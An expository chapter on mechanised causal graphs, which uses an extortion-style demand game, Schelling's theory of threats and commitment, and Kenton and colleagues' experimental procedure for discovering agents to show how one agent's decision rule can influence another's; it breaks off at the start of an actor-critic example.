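# Mechanised causal graphs and influence on another agent's decision rule

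## Decisions, decision rules and how a threat works

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects. Researchers who study strategic behaviour use such graphs to describe situations in which several agents make choices that affect one another. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, including the rule by which each agent chooses. Threats and commitments are a natural test for these graphs, because someone who makes a threat is trying to change how another agent chooses. The demand game is a small example that introduces the basic ideas.

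### The demand game

A threatener has demanded a payment from a target. The target moves first and either pays or refuses. The threatener sees this choice, then either harms the target or does nothing. A payment transfers 3 units from the target to the threatener. Harm lowers the target's payoff by 5 units and the threatener's by 1. The payoffs, with the threatener's first, are as follows.

| | Threatener does no harm | Threatener harms |
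|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | (0, 0) | (−1, −5) |
| Target pays | (3, −3) | (2, −8) |

The threatener acts after the target has paid or refused, so the act cannot change that choice. The threatener's rule for when to act can still influence whether the target pays, because a target who believes that the threatener will harm it if and only if it refuses does better to pay, losing 3 units instead of 5.

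### Decisions, decision rules and policies

A decision is the action an agent takes on one occasion. Here A stands for the threatener's decision and B for the target's. A decision rule is a function from what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules, one for each of its decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses these terms in the same way, and much of the formal work on mechanised graphs builds on that paper.

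Each agent in the demand game decides only once, so each policy contains a single rule. The target observes nothing before it chooses, and its rule is to pay, to refuse, or to pay with some probability. The threatener observes whether the target paid or refused, then chooses whether to harm. It therefore has four pure (non-random) rules: never harm, always harm, harm only if refused, and harm only if paid.

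Rules can also be probabilistic. If the threatener harms with probability *r* after a refusal and never after a payment, the target expects to lose 5*r* by refusing and 3 by paying, so it does better to pay whenever *r* is greater than 3/5. A threat can therefore work even when the target thinks the threatener has a fair chance of not carrying it out.

A decision rule also specifies what the agent would do in situations that never arise. If the target pays, "never harm" and "harm only if refused" produce the same events, so an observer who watched the game once could not tell which rule the threatener had. The two rules differ only in what the threatener would have done after a refusal, and that difference is the target's whole reason to pay.

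### The game as a causal graph

The causal graph of the demand game has four variables: the two decisions and the two agents' payoffs. An arrow runs from B to A because the threatener responds to what the target did, but no arrow runs from A to B. Arrows also run from both decisions to both payoffs.

An intervention is a change to a variable from outside the system. The standard notation is Judea Pearl's do-operator, where do(A = harm) sets A to "harm" whatever its usual causes would have produced. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into A and leaves the rest in place.

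Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Suppose the target pays with probability 1/2 and the threatener harms it if and only if it refuses. Someone who observes harm can conclude that the target refused. But if an outsider forces the threatener to harm, the probability of a refusal is still 1/2, because the target made its choice earlier and for its own reasons. Intervening on the target's decision does affect the threatener, which does no harm under do(B = pay) and harms under do(B = refuse). Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an essay on the incentives of agents, state more generally that information can flow in both directions along a causal arrow, while influence flows only forward.

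An influence diagram is a graph of this kind with special nodes for decisions and payoffs. By convention, decisions are squares, payoffs (or "utilities") are diamonds and chance events are circles. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before choosing. The decision node has no probabilities attached, because the agent supplies them when it chooses a decision rule.

A causal game is an influence diagram with one or more agents, in which the arrows represent causal relations. Once every agent has a decision rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and the do-operator applies as usual. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives compact definitions of these objects and of the equilibrium concepts that follow.

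### Three equilibria, one of them credible

A policy is a best response if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected payoff, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that a forecast that is not an equilibrium could not be common belief, because if everyone believed it, at least one agent would have a reason to depart from it.

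To find the equilibria of the demand game, it helps to set out the result of each of the threatener's pure rules.

| Threatener's rule | If the target pays | If the target refuses | Target's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | Refuse |
| Harm only if refused | (3, −3) | (−1, −5) | Pay |
| Harm only if paid | (2, −8) | (0, 0) | Refuse |
| Always harm | (2, −8) | (−1, −5) | Refuse |

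Against a target who pays, the threatener's best rules are "never harm" and "harm only if refused", both of which bring it 3. Against a target who refuses, its best rules are "never harm" and "harm only if paid", both of which bring it 0. Matching these with the last column leaves three Nash equilibria in pure rules:

- the target refuses and the threatener never harms;
- the target refuses and the threatener harms only if paid;
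- the target pays and the threatener harms only if refused.

The third equilibrium looks like successful extortion. It satisfies the definition because the target pays, so the threatener never has to carry out the harm, and its rule of harming after a refusal does not lower its payoff. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would get −1 for harming and 0 for doing nothing, so a threatener who was still free to choose at that point would do nothing.

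Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that takes this into account. A subgame is a part of the game that the agents can treat as a game in itself, such as what remains of the demand game after a refusal. A set of policies is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The threatener does better not to harm both after a refusal (0 against −1) and after a payment (3 against 2), so "never harm" is the only rule that is optimal in both cases. A target who can work this out refuses, so only the first of the three equilibria is subgame perfect.

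The harm in the third equilibrium is a non-credible threat. Hammond and colleagues use this term for a choice that would not be in an agent's interest to carry out if the occasion came. The term also covers choices that nobody would use as a threat. In the second equilibrium, for example, the threatener's rule is to harm a target who pays, which is equally non-credible but only discourages the payment the threatener wants.

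Hammond and colleagues give a similar example with two robots in a warehouse. The first robot fulfils orders either quickly, at some risk of breakages, or slowly. The second sees which the first chose and decides whether to patrol for broken items. In one Nash equilibrium, the second robot patrols regardless and the first works quickly. Patrolling after slow work is a non-credible threat, because the second robot would get 5 from patrolling and 6 from staying put. But the second robot gains nothing from this threat either. It ends up with 5, while it gets 6 in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the same game, where the first robot works slowly. A threat is credible if the agent would follow through on it. The equilibrium definitions do not cover the separate question of whether the agent adopted its rule in order to influence another agent.

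### Schelling on threats, promises and commitment

The informal idea is older than the graphs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) examined how negotiators, states and criminals gain by limiting their own freedom, and wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

Schelling defines a threat as an assertion that one will respond to certain behaviour by the other party with an act one would clearly prefer not to carry out when the time came. He distinguishes this from a warning, such as a householder telling a trespasser that he will call the police, which he would want to do anyway. If the householder says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would prefer not to. The demand game involves a threat in this sense, because harming a target who has refused leaves the threatener 1 unit worse off. If the threatener gained from inflicting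 the harm, the same words would be a warning.

A threat of this kind needs a commitment, made either by giving up the choice or by changing one's own incentives. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller knows this, and can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

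The same device works in the demand game. Suppose the threatener arranges to lose 2 units if it does not punish a refusal. After a refusal, it would then get −1 for harming the target and −2 for doing nothing, so it would harm the target. The target foresees this and pays, so the threatener collects 3 and never incurs the penalty. Extortion is now subgame perfect because the threatener lowered its own payoff for doing nothing after a refusal.

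Schelling also distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what one will do and gives the advantage of moving first, from a threat, which fixes how one will react. He describes a threat as "a commitment to a strategy for second move". The table of rules shows why the demand game calls for this conditional kind of commitment. The target pays only if the threatener is bound to harm it for refusing and not for paying. If the threatener bound itself to harm in every case, the target would refuse, because it would lose 5 by refusing and 8 by paying. The target would also refuse if the threatener bound itself never to harm.

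The second half of that rule is a promise that a target who pays will not be harmed. According to Schelling, promises matter wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. For example, a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner may be unable to do so because the prisoner has no convincing way to promise silence. In the demand game, the promise is credible without a commitment, because the threatener already prefers not to harm a target who has paid. In other games, the promise needs a commitment too. Schelling describes one in which the second mover would gain by punishing even a compliant opponent. The threat alone fails there because the opponent would get 1 by defying it and 0 by complying. It works only if the second mover also promises to forgo the gain. Schelling concludes that threats and promises are best understood as two aspects of a single tactic of conditional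 self-commitment.

Schelling argues that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener, disputing a view he attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the demand game, the target has reason to pay because it would lose more from the harm (5) than from the payment (3). The threatener's own loss affects how hard it is to make the threat believable. If causing the harm set the threatener back 50 units instead of 1, a threatener that had visibly bound itself would still get paid, but it would need a much larger penalty to bind itself with.

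A threat can work only if the target learns of the commitment before it chooses. A later threat cannot move a target that has already committed itself to refusing and has made this known. Schelling therefore defines a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice by affecting that person's expectations of how the mover will behave.

### From the informal idea to a graph

Schelling's book directly influenced formal game theory. Myerson points out that theorists of the 1950s often reduced a game to a single stage at which all players choose complete plans at once, as in the table of rules above. This reduction tends to hide the questions of timing and information that Schelling cared about. Myerson traces John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's later interest in non-cooperative games, including Selten's interest in commitment problems, to their reading of Schelling.

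Subgame perfection restored the timing, but it did not add the influence of one agent's decision rule on another's to the causal graph. In the demand game, the graph has one arrow between the two decisions, from the target's to the threatener's. A threat works through influence in the other direction, from the threatener's rule to the target's, and the graph has no nodes for rules. Hammond and colleagues observe that game-theoretic models usually treat the process by which agents arrive at their policies as external to the model. One workaround is to hold every other agent's policy fixed and analyse a single decision. Everitt and colleagues caution that this is not always appropriate because policies adapt. For example, an adversary who knows that one has more information may behave more cautiously. Threats also depend on adaptation, since making one would be pointless if the target's rule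 could not adapt to it.

A mechanised graph gives each rule a node, so it can contain an arrow from the threatener's rule to the target's. But that arrow may not show why the threatener adopted its rule. Suppose two threateners both harm the target only if it refuses. One has a violent temper and would behave this way even if nobody ever gave in. The other dislikes violence and has bound itself to the rule because it expects the target to give in. Their rules are identical and have the same effect on a target who knows them, but only the second threatener adopted its rule for the sake of that effect. The central question for this subject is whether a graph with nodes for rules can represent an agent as acting in order to shape another agent's rule.

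## Drawing a graph with nodes for decision rules

A mechanised graph adds the nodes for rules as a second layer above the ordinary causal graph. A modeller draws it in three steps.

### The construction

The first step is to draw the object-level causal graph, which contains the ordinary variables. In the demand game, these are the two decisions, B and A, and the two payoffs, U₁ for the threatener and U₂ for the target. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and change, and to make sure no value of one variable rules out a value of another. A graph with separate nodes for "the target pays" and "the target keeps its money" would break the second rule.

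The second step gives every object-level variable exactly one new parent, its mechanism variable. The mechanism variable determines how the object-level variable depends on its other parents.

| Mechanism | What it fixes in the demand game |
|---|---|
| B̃ | The probability *q* that the target pays |
| Ã | The probability *r* of harm after a refusal and *s* of harm after a payment |
| Ũ₁ | The threatener's payoff for each combination of acts |
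| Ũ₂ | The target's payoff for each combination of acts |

For example, the rule "harm only if refused" is the value *r* = 1, *s* = 0 of Ã. Making the threatener lose 50 units instead of 1 when it causes harm would change Ũ₁. If the game included a chance event, such as a coin toss, the mechanism for the toss would be the coin's bias.

Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining a game that the same agents play many times, learning between rounds but not within them. The object-level variables take new values in each round, while the mechanisms are the stable patterns that remain once learning has settled.

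The third step adds the mechanism edges, which are arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from Ã to B̃ means that the target's rule responds to the threatener's rule. Each of the two decision rules in the demand game could respond to any of the other three mechanisms, so there are six possible arrows. To choose among them, the modeller needs an assumption about how agents pick their rules.

### Two formal definitions

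Kenton and colleagues build on structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents and an unobserved random term. Their mechanised structural causal model divides the variables into two sets of equal size, object-level variables and mechanism variables, and each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism parent. The object-level part of the graph may not contain cycles, but the mechanism part may. The model does not label nodes as decisions or payoffs, because Kenton and colleagues want to work out from experiments which variables are decisions.

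Hammond and colleagues start with the labels already in place. Their object-level graph is a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, a format that Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, proposed as a compact alternative to game trees. A mechanised MAID consists of three things:

- the object-level graph with its mechanism nodes and mechanism edges;
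- fixed values for the mechanisms of all payoffs and chance events, which every agent knows;
- a rationality relation for each decision.

### Rationality relations

A rationality relation pairs each setting of the other mechanisms with the decision rules that an agent might adopt in response. Hammond and colleagues require the relation to be serial, meaning that every setting is paired with at least one rule.

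The most familiar rationality relation is best response. In the demand game, a target who pays expects to lose 3 + 5*s*, and a target who refuses expects to lose 5*r*. The best-response relation for B̃ is therefore as follows:

- if *r* − *s* is greater than 3/5, the target pays;
- if *r* − *s* is less than 3/5, the target refuses;
- if *r* − *s* is exactly 3/5, the target may pay with any probability.

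The threatener's expected payoff is 3*q* − *qs* − (1 − *q*)*r*. It receives 3 when the target pays and loses 1 whenever it causes harm. Its best-response relation also has three cases:

- if *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, the threatener never harms (*r* = *s* = 0);
- if *q* = 1, it does no harm after a payment, but *r* can take any value;
- if *q* = 0, it does no harm after a refusal, but *s* can take any value.

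The case *q* = 1 shows why these are relations and not functions. If the target is certain to pay, the threatener has no reason to prefer either "never harm" or "harm only if refused", but the target would refuse if faced with the first rule and pay if faced with the second. A function would have to return a single rule, so the modeller would have to assume something about the threatener beyond best response.

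A rational outcome is a set of rules that satisfies every agent's relation at once. When each agent makes only one decision and the relations are best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. The demand game has two families of them. In the first, the target pays, with *s* = 0 and *r* at least 3/5. In the second, the target refuses, with *r* = 0 and any value of *s*. A question about the game therefore has a set of answers. For instance, the probability that the target pays is 1 in the first family and 0 in the second. Some games have no rational outcome, because a serial relation guarantees that each agent has a response but not that any one set of rules satisfies every relation.

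Other relations can express other assumptions, such as that an agent settles for any rule within a small margin of the best, or that it chooses at random. Hammond and colleagues also define a relation for subgame perfection, under which the threatener can only choose the rule "never harm", whatever the value of *q*.

Kenton and colleagues use functions because structural causal models consist of them. To obtain a unique rule, they assume that agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium and that each agent settles any remaining ties by a fixed order of preference among its rules, so it never switches between equally good rules without a reason.

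### Giving up independent mechanisms

Nodes for mechanisms are older than mechanised games. In a 2002 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid described influence diagrams in which each variable has an extra parent for the parameters of its distribution. According to Kenton and colleagues, Dawid acknowledged that these parameter variables might be linked to one another but did not consider such links. Hammond and colleagues call a graph with mechanism nodes but no arrows between them an "independent mechanised graph".

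Leaving out the arrows fits a common assumption in research on causality, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about any other. In Kenton and colleagues' example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

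Decision rules violate both parts of the principle. If the threatener's rule changes from "never harm" to "harm only if refused", a target who knows this switches from refusing to paying, so changing one mechanism changes another. Someone who learns that a well-informed target always pays can also infer that the threatener's rule makes refusing at least as bad for the target as paying. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and any mechanism relevant to one. They expect it to fail in much sociological data and in data that learning systems generate during training.

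The two definitions depart from independence to different degrees. In a mechanised MAID, mechanism edges point only to decision rules, so the mechanisms of payoffs and chance events do not depend on other mechanisms. A mechanised structural causal model can also have edges into these other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommender whose objective is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers fit that model to past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the system's payoff mechanism. If they obtain the model another way, there may be no such link. The ordinary influence diagram is the same in both cases, and only the mechanised graph shows the difference.

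### A graphical test for mechanism edges

Koller and Milch wanted to solve large games by breaking them into smaller ones, so they needed to know which decision rules an agent can ignore when it optimises its own. They called decision A strategically relevant to decision B if the agent making B needs to know the decision rule at A to choose well.

In one of their examples, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree to get a view of the ocean. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's decision rule, because the tree's chance of dying depends on whether he would call the doctor. Bob does not need to know Alice's rule, because once he has seen the state of the tree, how it became sick makes no difference to its chance of survival.

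The general test uses d-separation, a method of working out from a graph whether learning about one variable could provide information about another when some variables are already known. It considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path is open or blocked depends on the variables along it:

- In a chain (X → W → Z) or a fork (X ← W → Z), the path is open at W unless W is known.
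- In a collider (X → W ← Z), the path is blocked at W unless W, or something further downstream of W, is known.

A single blocked point is enough to block a path. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

In the demand game, B̃ → B → U₁ is a chain. Someone who knows that the target refused learns nothing more about the threatener's payoff along this path by finding out how likely the refusal was. Ã → A ← B is a collider. In a graph without mechanism edges, the target's choice alone gives no information about the threatener's rule. But someone who has seen the threatener do harm, and then learns that the target had paid, can rule out "harm only if refused".

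Koller and Milch called their test s-reachability. They stated it for pairs of decisions, and Hammond and colleagues extend it to the mechanisms of payoffs and chance events. To find out whether the mechanism of a variable V is relevant to a decision D:

1. Take the object-level graph and give V an extra parent, which stands for its mechanism.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes before choosing D, as known.
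3. Check whether the extra parent is d-connected to any of the agent's own payoffs that lie downstream of D. If it is, draw an arrow from Ṽ to D̃.

The second step reflects that when the agent chooses, it has made its observations and is comparing the possible acts. Another mechanism therefore matters only if it affects an act's payoff in that situation. Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to each decision paired with every other variable when they convert an influence diagram into a mechanised graph. Koller and Milch draw their arrows in the opposite direction, from a decision to the decision whose rule it relies on.

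The test is more reliable when it finds no connection. Koller and Milch proved that a rule is then irrelevant in every game with the same graph. When the test does find a connection, they proved only that the rule is relevant in at least one such game. Suppose the harm in the demand game reduced the target's payoff by 2 units instead of 5. Paying would still reduce it by 3, so the target would refuse to pay regardless of the threatener's rule. The graph would not change, so the test would still find a connection from Ã to the target's payoff.

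### The demand game under two kinds of rationality

Applying the test to the six possible arrows in the demand game gives the following results.

| Possible arrow | Known variables | Path to the agent's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ã → B̃ | B | Ã → A → U₂ | Open: draw the arrow |
| B̃ → Ã | A and B | B̃ → B → U₁ | Blocked at B |
| Ũ₁ → Ã | A and B | Ũ₁ → U₁ | Open: draw the arrow |
| Ũ₂ → B̃ | B | Ũ₂ → U₂ | Open: draw the arrow |
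| Ũ₁ → B̃ | B | Ũ₁ → U₁ ← A → U₂ | Blocked at U₁ |
| Ũ₂ → Ã | A and B | Ũ₂ → U₂ ← A → U₁ | Blocked at U₂ |

When the table shows a blocked path between two variables, the other paths between them are blocked too. Three mechanism edges remain: each agent's rule responds to its own payoffs, and the target's rule also responds to the threatener's.

The arrow from Ã to B̃ is the one that could not appear in the object-level graph. It runs from the second mover's decision rule to the first mover's, against the order of play. This is possible because the target responds to what the threatener would do, which can be settled before either acts. The arrow means that the target would choose differently if the threatener's rule were different. It does not mean that a threat is being made, and it is present even though the subgame perfect threatener never harms anyone.

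The graph has no arrow from the threatener's payoffs to the target's rule, although the target has good reason to care about those payoffs. An arrow represents a direct response with all other mechanisms held fixed, and once the target knows what the threatener would do, the threatener's reasons make no further difference to it. The threatener's payoffs still affect the target indirectly, through Ã, which is how Schelling's self-imposed penalty works.

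The missing arrow from B̃ to Ã depends on subgame perfection. A subgame perfect threatener has to choose well both after a refusal and after a payment. Since it sees which has happened, its choice doesn't depend on how likely each was.

Under plain best response, the threatener maximises its average payoff across the situations that might arise, and a situation with zero probability has no weight in the average.

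| Target's rule | Threatener's pure best responses | Rules allowed by subgame perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Never harm; harm only if refused | Never harm |
| Always refuse | Never harm; harm only if paid | Never harm |
| Pay with probability 1/2 | Never harm | Never harm |

The middle column changes with the target's rule, so B̃ is now relevant to Ã and the graph needs a fourth mechanism edge. The two decision rules then form a cycle. Both definitions allow cycles among mechanisms.

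For best response, Hammond and colleagues add a second condition to the test. A mechanism is also relevant if it is d-connected to something the agent observes, this time without conditioning on any variables. B̃ meets this condition because it is a parent of B, which the threatener observes. Fox's doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), gives a detailed proof that shows where the extra arrows come from. Fox constructs a decision rule that performs badly in one situation. The rule is a best response while that situation has zero probability, but not once a change to another mechanism makes the situation possible.

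The same thing happens with chance events. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which, decides whether to go to university before applying to a firm. The proportion of workers who are hard-working is not directly relevant to the worker's decision rule under subgame perfection, but it is under best response, because if no workers were lazy, a best response could have a lazy worker do anything.

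Hammond and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The modeller lists the probabilities an agent would need to identify its acceptable rules, then draws an arrow from every mechanism that could change any of these probabilities. A subgame perfect threatener needs only the probabilities of its payoffs given both acts, while a best-responding threatener also needs the probability that the target pays. If the agents chose their rules without regard to anything else, the list would be empty and there would be no mechanism edges.

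Two modellers could therefore agree on the order of moves, the payoffs and what each agent observes, and still draw different mechanism edges because they assumed different kinds of rationality. A mechanised graph is incomplete without a statement of that assumption, which also affects how to interpret the arrows. In the best-response version of the demand game, the arrow from B̃ to Ã is there only because a threatener facing a target who always pays is indifferent about what it would do after a refusal. The arrow is therefore not a sign that the threatener adapts its threat to the target. The arrow from Ã to B̃ is less sensitive to the choice of assumption, since it appears under both.

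### Observing an act without knowing the reason for it

Under subgame perfection, the threatener can ignore the target's rule because it sees what the target did. In some other games, seeing the decision is not enough. Koller and Milch describe a simple card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees that decision but not the card, and then decides whether to bet as well. The second player still needs to know the first player's rule, because the rule determines what the decision reveals about the card.

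A change to the demand game has the same effect. Suppose that some targets have a guard, which the threatener cannot see. If the threatener harms a target who has refused, it now gains 1 unit if there is no guard and loses 4 if there is. After a refusal, harm is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a guard is below 1/5. If only guarded targets refuse, every target who refuses has a guard, so the threatener should do nothing. If all targets refuse, the probability of a guard after a refusal is the proportion of all targets who have one, so the threatener should do harm as long as that proportion is below 1/5.

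In the graph, the guard G is a parent of both B and U₁, which creates the path B̃ → B ← G → U₁. B is a collider on this path, and the threatener knows B, so the path is open. The target's rule is now relevant to the threatener's rule even under subgame perfection. The threatener uses the target's rule to interpret the target's refusal, so the arrow from B̃ to Ã represents more than indifference.

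### Policies in the wrong layer

A common mistake is to draw a policy as if it were an object-level variable. Kenton and colleagues find an example in a 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt on learning agents whose actions a human can override. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which the human may modify by replacing it with another. Langlois and Everitt drew the agent's policy as a decision node, with an arrow into it from the modification.

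They wanted their diagram to represent that an agent may adopt a different policy if it knows how the overrides work. But because arrows into a decision stand for observations, the diagram could suggest that the agent sees the result of the override before acting, which it does not. Kenton and colleagues redraw the example with the agent's actions in the object-level graph, where each action depends only on the state. They show the influence of the overrides as a mechanism edge from the mechanism that determines which action takes effect to the agent's decision rule.

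The corresponding mistake in the demand game would be to add a node for the threatener's policy to the object-level graph, with an arrow from it to B. This would describe a game in which the threatener's policy is an event during play, which the target observes before choosing. The target's decision rule would then have to specify a response to every policy the threatener might reveal, rather than a single probability of paying. In the mechanised graph, B has no observed parents, and the arrow from Ã to B̃ represents the target's sensitivity to the threatener's rule.

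## Finding the edges by experiment

The graphical test for mechanism edges needs a graph in which the modeller has already labelled the decisions and payoffs. With an unfamiliar system, such as software built from several learning components, the modeller may be unsure of those labels. Kenton and colleagues devised a procedure for deriving both the edges and the labels from experiments.

The procedure relies on their definition of an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

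Watching a system is not enough to identify an agent, since the rock and the plug do the same thing. In 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed that an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly with a goal than without one. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent. The test is also of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of that behaviour is already as short as it can be.

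### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides whether to head left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it headed for with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. X is the square where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's payoff (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

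A mouse that heads right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. For a mouse that heads left, it is 0.3. The first probability minus the second is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). This is positive when *p* and *q* are on the same side of 0.5 and negative when they are on opposite sides, so the best rule flips whenever exactly one of them crosses 0.5.

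| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance of cheese heading left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In the mechanised graph, *p* is the value of X̃ and *q* is the value of Ũ. The mouse's rule depends on both, so there are arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃.

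An experimenter could easily miss these arrows. Lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change the mouse's best rule, and neither would changing *p* and *q* together from their values in the first row of the table to those in the last. In the demand game, raising the probability of harm after a refusal from 0 to 1/2 would not make the target pay, because the target starts to pay only at 3/5.

The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change, so the experiment runs over many rounds. For a mechanism intervention, the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese in every round, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and estimates its rule from many later choices. Moving the cheese in only one round, after the mouse has settled on a rule, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it.

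### From interventions to arrows

The first stage of the procedure, which Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery, tests each possible arrow separately. To find out whether there is an arrow from W to V, the experimenter:

1. fixes every variable other than W and V by intervention;
2. sets W to one value and then to another;
3. draws the arrow if the distribution of V differs between the two, for any pair of values of W and any setting of the other variables.

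The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, so there are thirty possible arrows. Each test leaves only V free, so the method still works when the mechanisms form a cycle. The procedure returns an error unless it finds exactly one mechanism parent for each object-level variable.

In the demand game, the experimenter tests for an arrow from Ã to B̃ by holding both payoff mechanisms fixed and imposing different rules on the threatener. The target refuses under "never harm" and pays under "harm only if refused", so there is an arrow. To test for an arrow from Ũ₁ to B̃, the experimenter holds the threatener's rule, Ã, fixed and varies the threatener's payoffs, for instance by adding a penalty for failing to punish a refusal. The target's behaviour stays the same, so there is no arrow. If Ã had not been fixed, the penalty would have changed the threatener's rule and,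 through it, the target's, and the experimenter would have wrongly drawn an arrow from Ũ₁ to B̃.

### Telling goals from means

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to the mouse only because of the cheese, so the arrows into D̃ do not show which of them the mouse wants. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues use a structural mechanism intervention, which sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. Feeding the mouse at random, wherever it ends up, would be such an intervention on U. The intervention has to be at the mechanism level so that the mouse can learn about it.

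A mechanism edge from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the children of W ignore W;
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when the children of V ignore V.

The first condition is that W matters for its own sake. The edge from Ũ to D̃ meets it because U has no children, but the edge from X̃ to D̃ does not, because a mouse fed at random has no reason to adapt to the ice.

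The second condition is that V's mechanism responds because of what V brings about. The edge from Ũ to D̃ meets it too. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the location of the cheese would not affect its decision rule. The condition also excludes responses that serve no purpose, such as the response of the recommender's payoff mechanism when engineers fit it to past user data.

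The second stage of the procedure uses the edges to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a payoff if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance events. Decisions and payoffs belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or in a chain.

The demand game has two terminal edges, from Ũ₁ to Ã and from Ũ₂ to B̃. These edges share no node, so the procedure finds two agents and matches each with the correct payoff. The edge from Ã to B̃ is not terminal, because the target would ignore the threatener's rule if harm no longer affected anyone's payoff. Like the mouse responding to the ice, the target responds to the threatener's rule only because of its effect on payoffs.

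The modeller can also convert a game graph into a labelled mechanised graph by drawing the mechanism edges with the graphical test and marking an edge from a payoff as terminal if the decision affects that payoff by a path that does not pass through another of the agent's payoffs. Kenton and colleagues prove that converting the result back restores the original game graph. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose information, because a game graph cannot represent an arrow into a mechanism that is not a decision rule.

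### The assumptions and the theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two stages together recover the true game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and payoffs form a connected group of their own, with at least one of each. A decision and a payoff are connected if the decision affects the payoff without going through another of the agent's payoffs.
2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium.
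3. Each agent settles ties between equally good rules by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. For every variable, the experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship between the variable and its parents.

The proof shows why the fifth assumption is so broad. Given any decision and a path from it to one of the agent's own payoffs, the experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it and makes all other variables independent of the decision. The payoff is then 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter inverts the payoff, the agent chooses 0. Its decision rule has responded to a change in the payoff's mechanism, which reveals the terminal edge.

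A variable that is not a payoff cannot produce such an edge. Once its children no longer depend on it, the variable has no effect on any agent's payoff, so an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order has no reason to change its decision rule.

The theorem guarantees that the procedure finds the correct edges if the experimenter knows the exact distribution of every variable under every intervention, but measuring a decision rule exactly would take infinitely many rounds. The guarantee also depends on the form of rationality in the second assumption. If the threatener maximises only its average payoff, the experimenter could find an arrow from B̃ to Ã that is absent under subgame perfection.

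If the assumptions only partly hold, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions. It can find a decision only if the model includes the payoff or a variable on a causal path to it, that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and some available intervention changes the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

### Responding through another agent's rule

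Actor-critic learning shows why holding other mechanisms fixed is important. In this common design for learning systems, a critic estimates the reward each action would bring (Q), and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action (A). The action influences the state of the environment (S), which determines the reward (R). Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility as minus the squared error of that estimate.

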